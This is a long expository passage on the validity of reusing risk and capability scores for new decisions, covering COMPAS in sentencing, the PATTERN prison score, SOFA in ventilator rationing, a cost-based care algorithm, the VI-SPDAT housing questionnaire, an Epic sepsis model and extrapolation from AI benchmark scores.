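The court was confident about the tests' accuracy. It noted in passing that the drug and alcohol questionnaire was right about 95% of the time on average across treatment settings, but only 85% of the time in programmes for sex offenders. The questionnaire was meant for treatment settings, and a courtroom differs more from any of them than they differ from each other.

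### Wisconsin's warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His COMPAS risk scores were high on all three scales. The presentence report, which probation staff prepare for the judge, included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

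Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that Northpointe had not designed COMPAS for decisions about incarceration, and that using it that way created a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone was. He compared COMPAS to the methods insurers use to identify risky groups of drivers. He said a judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

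The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much of this. It called the tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence, since sentencing also aims at deterrence and retribution, and COMPAS addresses only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. But it let judges go on seeing the scores, as long as they explained what else supported the sentence and the presentence report carried five warnings:

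- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
- The comparison group is national, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe intended the tool for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

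The testing profession's Standard 1.4 would have required anyone using a test for an unvalidated purpose to justify that use. The Wisconsin court required the state only to tell judges that nobody had justified using the risk scores in sentencing.

The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but not to determine whether the offender goes to prison. For a defendant who is eligible for probation, these are nearly the same question. One justice tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Whether a judge relied on the score then depends on the judge's own account. The judge who sentenced Loomis said afterwards that he would have received exactly the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court took this as a reason to uphold the sentence.

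The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings probably won't change how judges weigh a score. The warnings mention criticisms but don't indicate how strong they are, so a judge who wants to discount a score can't tell by how much. Judges may also be subject to anchoring, letting a number influence a later estimate even when the number is weak evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court itself had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", yet it had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief explaining the tool.

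### How a need for treatment becomes a reason for prison

Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, calls the use of these scores in sentencing "off-label", by analogy with doctors who prescribe a drug for a condition that regulators have not approved it for. Collins accepts that off-label prescribing is common and often helps patients, so the comparison does not settle whether judges should use the scores. Collins argues that the prediction stays the same in sentencing, but the decision, the theory of punishment behind it and the consequences of a mistake all change.

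Corrections staff work with people whom a judge has already sentenced. Many follow the risk-need-responsivity principle, which gives the most intensive help to the people most likely to reoffend and targets the causes of their offending. One analysis that Collins cites found that intervention cut reoffending by 19% among high-risk offenders but raised it by 4% among low-risk ones, perhaps because it disrupted their jobs or put them among more serious offenders. Under this principle, a high score is a reason to give someone more help with rehabilitation, but a judge deciding between probation and prison is more likely to treat it as a reason to keep that person away from the public (incapacitation).

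The move to sentencing matters most for items that describe needs, such as employment and education. Parole boards in the 1970s used short questionnaires, mostly about criminal history, and their developers eventually dropped employment and education because these correlated strongly with race. Developers of later tools put such items back, partly because staff could do something about them.

Two defendants may have the same conviction and criminal record, but one has a job and a supportive family, while the other is unemployed, left school early and uses drugs. The second defendant gets a higher score on a tool that counts these circumstances. A probation officer could respond with job training and drug treatment. If a judge responds with a longer sentence, the second defendant spends more time in prison for the same crime because of being unemployed and using drugs. Collins points out that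 under federal law it is generally inappropriate to consider education, vocational skills and employment when deciding prison terms.

This objection applies to some scores more than others. Northpointe's guide says that COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of changeable factors such as drug use and criminal associates. But according to Lightbourne, the formula for violent reoffending includes a scale for work and education, and Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high on that score without ever having committed a violent offence. The Indiana Supreme Court answered the objection differently, reasoning that the LSI-R gave the judge no new kind of information because Indiana law already requires presentence reports to cover a defendant's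 family, education, employment and finances. That is true, but a judge who reads that a defendant is unemployed can treat that as a reason for help rather than punishment. The judge can't easily separate unemployment out once it is part of a risk score.

Mistakes also do more harm at sentencing. Collins cites an estimate that the best tools are right about 70% of the time. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and a tool correctly classifies 70% of them and 70% of the other 600. It labels 280 of the 400 as high-risk, but also 180 of the 600, so 39% of the people with the label would not have reoffended. Those 180 people might have to attend courses they do not need if the label is used in probation, but they might go to prison if it is used in sentencing.

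Developers often set the tools to overestimate risk, because a missed reoffender may harm somebody. If a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary course of treatment, treatment makes sense for anyone with more than a 20% chance of reoffending, since 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. A judge who thinks an unnecessary year in prison is as bad as a missed reoffence should require more than a 50% chance before adding the year. Someone with a 35% chance should then get the treatment but not the extra year. If the cutoff for "high risk" was chosen for treatment decisions, that person would be labeled high risk, and the judge couldn't tell from the label that their chance of reoffending was below 50%.

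The meaning of a score also depends on what counts as reoffending. Many tools treat a violent crime and a minor theft alike, and some count any arrest, even if no charge follows. A high score may therefore mean that someone will probably be arrested again, which is a sensible reason for closer supervision but a poor one for a long prison term. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin (2017) argues that developers make policy choices when they define recidivism and set the threshold for "high risk", usually without guidance from lawmakers.

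In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the risk-scoring tool COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants in a Florida county as future criminals nearly twice as often as white ones. Anthony Flores and colleagues disputed the finding. One of their objections was that the journalists had tested COMPAS on people awaiting trial, whereas its developers had designed it for people under supervision after their cases were over. If that objection is sound, it also counts against using COMPAS at sentencing, when the defendant's case is not yet over.

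### Do judges do better with a score?

Supporters of the scores reply that judges have always predicted who will reoffend, and that without a tool they do it by intuition. Hyatt and Chanenson likewise say that courts rely on some assessment of risk in almost every sentencing decision, though judges generally don't explain it. Many studies have found statistical predictions more accurate than professional judgment. If so, judges without the score would make the same prediction with worse information.

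The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In a 2018 study that Collins describes, people answering an online survey predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, though the comparison is indirect because they were not judges with a defendant in front of them. More importantly, a tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions. The court rulings provide only anecdotes about how scores affect sentences. The judge in Loomis's case said that the score had made no difference to the sentence. But when Paul Zilly was sentenced for stealing a lawnmower in Wisconsin, the prosecutor recommended a year in jail, and the judge imposed two years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores. After Zilly appealed, the term was reduced to 18 months, which the judge said would probably have been the original sentence without the scores.

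Virginia offers better evidence because it introduced risk scores statewide. It is also a favourable test because its sentencing commission built the tools for sentencing instead of borrowing them from prisons. One tool identifies low-risk people among those whom the guidelines would send to prison for drug or property crimes, so that judges can give them milder sentences. The legislature originally wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk. The other tool, for sex offenders, raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300% for those with higher scores, so a maximum of 10 years can become 15, 20 or 40.

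Judges often did not follow the first tool's recommendations. Collins reports that in the 2014 fiscal year, 47.5% of the people assessed had scores low enough for an alternative sentence, but only about 38% of those people, or 18% of everyone assessed, received one. The alternative was often still a term in a local jail.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how the scores affected felony sentences in Virginia. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The state had explicitly told judges that the tool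 should reduce the number of people in prison, according to a summary of Stevenson's talk in the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). The summary also reports racial disparities in the scores.

Part of the reason is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many people also consider them less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may therefore believe the prediction without thinking it justifies a longer one. The Wisconsin court had noticed the same conflict when it said that sentencing has purposes that a prediction does not address.

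These results match neither the supporters' promise of less crime and less prison nor Collins's fear that the scores would increase incarceration overall, though people with higher scores did get longer sentences. The results may not hold elsewhere, because most states gave judges a borrowed tool and little instruction on how to use it. In an earlier brief comparing Virginia with Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects "depend crucially on how judges use them". In Kane's terms, researchers had gathered evidence for the link from a score to later arrests, and the Virginia study tests the link from a score to a better sentence. In most states, nobody had examined that second link before judges began using the scores.

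The practice has spread anyway. The American Law Institute, whose model laws influence many states, endorsed it in 2017. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the Virginia study lists states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Colorado, Idaho, Oregon and Illinois.

### A federal prison score used for release

Repurposing a prison risk score can also help prisoners leave prison sooner. The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to assess the risks and needs of federal prisoners, and the department introduced PATTERN in 2019. It predicts whether somebody will be arrested again or go back to federal prison within three years of release. Staff use it to assign programmes, and prisoners earn credits by taking part. Those with a minimum or low risk level can generally use the credits to move sooner to home confinement or supervised release.

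In March 2020, as COVID-19 began to spread in prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to move suitable prisoners to home confinement. Staff had to consider each prisoner's age, health, conduct and offence, along with the PATTERN score, and give no priority to anyone above the minimum risk level. Prisoners rated low risk, one level above minimum, therefore got no priority for home confinement, even though they could use their credits under the Act.

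PATTERN suits this decision better than COMPAS suits sentencing, because the Bureau needed to know what people would do outside prison. But the developers had tested it on people in the three years after an ordinary release, not on people confined to their homes under monitoring. The score also doesn't measure who would benefit most from leaving. Suppose a healthy 35-year-old has a 10% chance of rearrest, and a 68-year-old with heart disease and a long record has a 25% chance. With a cut-off between the two, only the younger prisoner would qualify, although the virus is far more dangerous to the older one. PATTERN gives older people lower scores, so selecting people by score often favours those most at risk from the virus, but it can exclude older prisoners with long records.

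The developers reported accuracy close to 0.80 for PATTERN, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS in California on the same measure. But the Justice Department reviewed PATTERN in 2021 and found that it overpredicted reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. The department also found scoring errors that had put thousands of prisoners at the wrong risk level, and it adopted a corrected version in 2022. The Bureau was still using PATTERN for the credits in 2025. If an error moved a prisoner from minimum to low risk in 2020, the prisoner might have lost nothing under the credit scheme but would have lost priority for home confinement during the pandemic.

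## What happened when medical and welfare scores were given new jobs?

Hospitals and housing agencies have also put existing scores to new uses when they needed a quick way to rank people. In 2020, many American plans for rationing ventilators relied on a measure of organ failure. Health systems have used forecasts of medical spending to pick patients for extra care, and cities have used a short questionnaire to decide which homeless people to house first.

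### From describing organ failure to rationing ventilators

In 1994 a working group of European intensive care doctors devised the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to record how badly a patient's organs were failing. Staff score each of six systems (lungs, circulation, brain, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4, using the worst values from the previous 24 hours, for a total of 0 to 24. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the paper that introduced the score, which described it as "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications".

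Patients with more organ failure are more likely to die, so researchers tested whether SOFA could also predict deaths. In general intensive care, it did so fairly well. Some doctors now mistakenly write that prediction was its original purpose. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, for example, describes SOFA as originally designed to predict deaths from sepsis.

When COVID-19 threatened to fill intensive care units, states and hospitals wrote or revised "crisis standards of care", which set out who gets a ventilator if there are too few. Sherak and colleagues cite a survey in which 20 of 26 such policies used SOFA. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes three systems that other planners widely copied. The one from Pennsylvania gave top priority to patients with scores below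 6, the one from New York to those below 8, and the one from Maryland to those below 9. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also considered chronic illness. In a severe shortage, only patients in the top group would get intensive care.

These plans assumed that SOFA, which was tested before COVID-19 existed, would predict deaths from the disease. Sherak and colleagues later checked this on 2,648 adults admitted with COVID-19 to a health system in the northeastern United States between March and August 2020. They compared SOFA with age alone, and repeated the comparison on 75,601 intensive care patients from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and COMPAS reached 0.70 in California.

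| Patients | SOFA | Age alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2014–15 | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| All COVID-19 admissions, 2020 | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| COVID-19 patients in intensive care, 2020 | 0.562 | 0.698 |

SOFA performed better than age among the earlier patients but worse among those with COVID-19. In the last row, the 95% confidence interval for SOFA runs from 0.486 to 0.639, so the score may have been no better than chance for the patients most likely to need a ventilator. However, that group had only 642 people.

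The cut-offs also worked poorly. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive, but only 33% of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died. The survival rate fell below 50% only among patients with scores of 12 or more.

Results from other hospitals are mixed. Raschke and colleagues reported in 2021 on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators, in 18 American intensive care units, according to a summary from NEJM. *C-TIME* gives the AUC as 0.59. But *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 for 320 patients with severe breathing problems at a single hospital in 2020. Only 111 of them went on a ventilator, so they were a more mixed group than Raschke's patients. Range restriction, which also complicated the studies of hiring tests, could therefore explain the gap between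 these two studies. It could not explain the result from Sherak and colleagues, because their COVID-19 patients had scores as widely spread as those in general intensive care. The two less favourable studies deserve more weight because they were larger and covered more hospitals.

Replacing SOFA with age would have improved the predictions, but a hospital would have had to defend rationing by age. It would also have needed to know how much a ventilator improves each patient's chances, which neither SOFA nor age measures.

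### Equal scores and unequal chances

A rationing plan also assumes that patients with the same score have the same chance of survival, whatever group they belong to. Statisticians call this calibration, and a score can be poorly calibrated for one group even if its overall AUC is good. Miller and colleagues checked SOFA's calibration using 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and white patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Under the Pennsylvania thresholds, 2.7% of Black patients in the top group died, compared with 3.8% of white patients, which means SOFA had overstated how sick the Black patients were.

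The kidney component was part of the reason. It relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Black patients in the study were also nearly eight years younger on average, but a small difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and illness.

To estimate the harm, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients until Black and white patients in the eligible group had equal death rates, which took two points. In a severe shortage under the Pennsylvania thresholds, this change would have moved 2,601 stays by Black patients, or 15.6%, into the top group.

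That figure probably overstates how many patients the score would have wronged. The 2,601 are the Black patients with scores of 6 or 7. The published counts for the Pennsylvania and New York systems imply that 9.4% of them died. Among white patients with the same scores, 11.1% died. The Black patients had better chances of survival than white patients with equal scores, but much worse than the average white patient in the top group. If a hospital had ranked everyone by their true chance of survival, it would probably have moved up only some of the 2,601.

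*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, SOFA would have wrongly denied top priority to 9.4% of Black patients. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the problem.

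The evidence from COVID-19 patients themselves is weaker. Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients in how well SOFA predicted death, or in survival among patients above any score cutoff of 3 or higher. Yet *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports that Black COVID-19 patients had higher scores than others without significantly more deaths, which is what miscalibration would produce. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 intensive care patients whom staff scored in advance during a COVID-19 surge. The share of Black patients in the lowest priority group was nearly twice that of other patients. This would have been a serious consequence, but it is not evidence of miscalibration on its own, because one group may really have been sicker.

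All these estimates of harm are hypothetical. When the study by Ashana and colleagues came out in March 2021, no hospital had yet needed to use its rationing plan, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute.

Intensive care doctors have since updated the score. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, used data from 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. SOFA-2 predicts death slightly better than the old version (an AUC of 0.79 against 0.77), but its developers still present it as a description of organ failure. Their rules put the experts' view of organ failure ahead of the data when the two conflicted.

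The developers of SOFA-2 did not test it by race, sex or age group. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did, in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, using 64,015 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. They found no significant difference in AUC between recorded racial groups. But the hospital had no record of race for 14.3% of patients, who died at nearly twice the overall rate, so this comparison leaves out many of the sickest people. The AUC was clearly lower for older patients, at 0.72 for those aged 75 or over compared with 0.85 for those under 45. Among patients with a score of 10, 24.5% of the older group died and 19.3% of the younger, though a plan that used SOFA-2 alone would rank them equally.

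### A spending forecast used to find the sickest patients

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

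The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it actually predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year. Its developer had always meant it for choosing patients, so this is a less obvious case of repurposing than SOFA, but its evaluation didn't match this use. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading products of this kind, including this one, on how accurately they predicted costs. Hospitals then used the forecasts to decide who most needed care.

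The score predicted costs fairly for both groups. In the top 5% of predicted risk, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

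The two results are compatible because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Even a perfect forecast of spending would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how this affected places in the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimates who lost a place more directly than the SOFA estimate does, because it compares people near the cut-off instead of the average health of everyone above it.

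The researchers trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. All three predicted every outcome reasonably well, so it would be wrong to conclude that the software could not find sick people. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
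|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the last model's top group was almost twice that in the first model's, although a buyer might regard the models as near substitutes based on the first two measures. An evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would have missed this difference.

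Doctors corrected very little of the bias, although they could see each patient's records before deciding on enrolment. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had filled the places at random among patients with the same scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared in October 2019, they were planning to put a better version into a future release.

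Even a better target doesn't test the assumption that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a question of cause and effect, and that health systems assume need is a good enough guide. Like the tutoring centre that gave its places to the weakest students, a hospital could rank need correctly and still give places to people the programme can't help much.

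### A triage questionnaire becomes a housing queue

The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) combines two older instruments. According to *Tackling Health Disparities for People Who Are Homeless*, the first assessed the main risks of death among people who had been homeless for more than six months. The second assessed people's needs so that staff could choose suitable help. *Scoping review of the characteristics assessed by vulnerability indices* describes the combined version as 50 yes-or-no questions about housing history, risks, social life and health, which produce a score from 0 to 20. An outreach worker can ask the questions on the street.

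Agencies in the United States, Canada and Australia later used the VI-SPDAT score to decide who got housing. In Perth, people needed a score above 9 to join a housing project called 50 Lives. *Tackling Health Disparities for People Who Are Homeless* mentions this rule and calls the VI-SPDAT "a validated tool" in the same passage, but doesn't say which decision the validation supported.

An outreach worker may need only a rough score to decide whom to talk to again, but a cut-off needs more precision. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 and a reliability of 0.75, a person's score in any one interview will typically be about 2 points above or below their average over many interviews (4 × √(1 − 0.75)). Someone with an average of 11 would score 9 or less about 23% of the time, and would then miss out on the Perth project because of when the interview took place or who conducted it.

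Few researchers had checked the real figures. Of the studies in the scoping review, only one examined the VI-SPDAT's reliability and validity.

In Los Angeles, Black people made up 9% of the population but 30% of homeless people. In December 2018, an official committee called for research on how the VI-SPDAT affected Black people. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes the resulting project, which was to examine the tool's accuracy and fairness and how staff administered it.

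To prove bias, researchers would have to show that Black people were more vulnerable than white people with equal scores. A lower average score among Black people would not be enough, just as unequal shares in a ventilator plan are not. The scores could plausibly understate Black people's vulnerability, because the questionnaire asks about emergency service use and mental health. Somebody who avoids hospitals or has never had a diagnosis may score lower than an equally ill person who sees doctors often. Medical spending understated Black patients' needs in a similar way. People may also be reluctant to tell a stranger about drug use or illness, and some groups may have more reason for distrust than others.

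In December 2020 OrgCode Consulting, which had created the VI-SPDAT with the charity Community Solutions, announced that it would phase out the tool, leaving local agencies to find their own replacements. Some researchers have built instruments for narrower purposes, such as the Homeless Health Access to Care Tool, which ranks people for healthcare. Currie, Grech and colleagues tested its reliability by asking clinicians to rate 18 fictional patients, first by instinct and then with the tool (*Multistage Psychometric Testing of the Homeless Health Access to Care Tool*, 2022). That is a sensible first test of a tool for prioritising people for healthcare, but it would not justify using the tool to allocate housing.

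### The same job in another hospital

A model can also do badly when its purpose hasn't changed. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An alert is supposed to mean the same thing in every hospital, and staff respond by checking the patient.

The first version gave each item in a patient's record the same weight everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this version's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of this range may come from how researchers test the model. It updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and many researchers count only the highest one. They may also define sepsis differently, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction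 Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines this issue.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which learns its weights from each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied a good deal between institutions, and most hospitals would find the number of false alarms a burden, as often happens when a condition is uncommon. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

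Local training is a reasonable remedy for the sepsis model because hospitals still want it to predict sepsis, but it would not have fixed the software that predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues' first model was in effect a local version of that software, trained to predict costs for the hospital's own patients. Of the three models, it selected the smallest share of Black patients. A hospital that validated it against the next year's bills would still have concluded that it worked.

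### Which inference failed?

In Kane's terms, SOFA and the cost forecast failed at extrapolation, the step from a score to what the decision depends on. The VI-SPDAT lacked support one step earlier, at generalization, because few researchers had checked whether people would get similar scores in a second interview. The sepsis model also failed at extrapolation in some hospitals, but they were drawing the original inference from its scores in a new place.

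| Score | Inference that failed or lacked support | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA | From organ failure to the chance of dying of COVID-19 | Scores and deaths of COVID-19 patients |
| SOFA | From equal scores to equal chances of survival | Death rates at each score, by group |
| Cost forecast | From expected spending to need for care | Illness at each score, by group |
| VI-SPDAT | From one interview to a stable score | Repeat interviews by different staff |
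| VI-SPDAT | From a higher score to a stronger claim on housing | Outcomes of similar people with and without housing |
| Epic sepsis model | From accuracy in some hospitals to accuracy in another | Local validation |

People could have gathered most of this evidence before relying on the scores. The exception is the first row, since nobody had data on COVID-19 patients when the pandemic began. But by August 2020, the health system that Sherak and colleagues studied had recorded 452 deaths among its COVID-19 admissions, and it calculated a SOFA score for every patient every four hours. A rationing plan could have required hospitals to compare scores with deaths as the records came in, and to stop using the score if it predicted deaths less accurately than age did.

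## How far do AI capability scores predict performance on untested tasks?

Developers publish scores for language models on mathematics, science, coding and office tasks, and buyers use them to guess how a model will do at untested work. The ventilator plans involved the same kind of extrapolation, from a measure of organ failure to deaths from a new disease. Current models can do a great deal of skilled work, so the guess will often be right, but buyers still need to know how far the score itself justifies their confidence.

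### Naming the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues first separate the claim, the object it is about and the evidence for it. The object may be a criterion, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the evidence measures that object and, if not, whether it bears on the object directly or only through a construct. The table applies these questions to their example of a model that solves 75% of a set of olympiad problems.

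| Claim based on the olympiad score | Object of the claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It will solve most new olympiad problems | The criterion that was measured | The problems cover the usual topics, and fresh ones give similar results |
| It will solve textbook linear algebra questions | A different criterion | Models with higher olympiad scores also do better on the textbook |
| It reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert | A construct | The score agrees with other measures of reasoning, does not merely reflect memory, and covers all the main parts of reasoning |

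One way to support the claim about linear algebra is to collect results from many models and show that olympiad scores predict textbook scores. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that this can be enough even if nobody agrees on what olympiad problems measure. The other is to argue that the olympiad score shows mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning helps with linear algebra. This argument needs evidence for both steps, but it may be the only option when nobody has results for the new task.

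They also apply the scheme to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. One developer presented its model's GPQA score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. The score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those sciences, though the experts may have left out some topics. Claims about other sciences, or about questions without a list of answers, require evidence from other tests, and a claim about general reasoning requires much more evidence.

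The best evidence of how a model will perform on a new task is a test on that task, and the test can be small. If a buyer tries a model on 100 typical examples and it gets 75 right, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 67% and 83%. Few published scores could predict the rate that precisely. But a small trial is likely to miss rare failures, and some outcomes take months to appear, so buyers will sometimes have to rely on scores from other tasks.

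### Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others

The main reason to expect a capability score to carry over is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Rankings on capability benchmarks mostly agreed. They often agreed as closely between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as between two reasoning benchmarks. (Safety benchmarks agreed much less.)

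The researchers found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they checked whether one ability score per model predicted the model's answers as well as two separate scores did. Separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. So the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" did little to distinguish the benchmarks, although summarisation did differ from the others.

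A model that leads on most capability benchmarks will probably also do well on a new one of a similar kind, whatever that benchmark is called. But a high score on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. A buyer whose task needs careful reasoning but little specialist knowledge therefore cannot assume that the top scorer on a reasoning benchmark is the right model.

Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order but give them very different scores. Suppose three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on one benchmark and 45%, 30% and 15% on another. The first benchmark correctly identifies the best model for the second task, but a buyer who expected that model to succeed nine times out of ten would find that it failed more than half the time. A correlation between benchmarks can therefore help someone choose between models, but it is not enough to determine whether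 any of them will perform well enough.

Question format also affects how well a score predicts performance on other tasks. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple-choice questions, short answers with an exact solution, or free answers graded by another language model. A shared format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept of how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with model-graded free answers differed most from the rest. A multiple-choice score is therefore weaker evidence about a job that involves writing reports than about one that involves choosing from a list, even if both jobs need the same knowledge.

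### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A more ambitious approach is to predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method called ADeLe, which rates tasks and models on the same scales. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers write a rubric for each of 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or coping with an unusual problem. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.
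2. A language model applies the rubrics to every question. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.
3. The model under evaluation answers the questions. For each demand, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of the demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. The level at which the model succeeds half the time is its ability.
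4. A statistical program learns how the ratings of a question relate to whether the model answered it correctly. It also takes account of how easy the question is to guess. Given the ratings of a new question, it estimates the model's probability of success.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, the third step gave an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The model answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. If the researchers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the percentage would have fallen below 40%, while the ability would have stayed at 4.3. The ability is therefore more useful than the percentage to someone whose questions are harder or easier than the benchmark's.

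The ratings can also help explain a failure. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a task that demands level 4, however high its score for subject knowledge, and an average score would not show this gap.

Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe on 15 models. They first predicted whether each model would correctly answer new questions from tasks that the predictor had been trained on, then withheld whole tasks, and finally whole benchmarks. They compared ADeLe with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler program that used a numerical summary of the words. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

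| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

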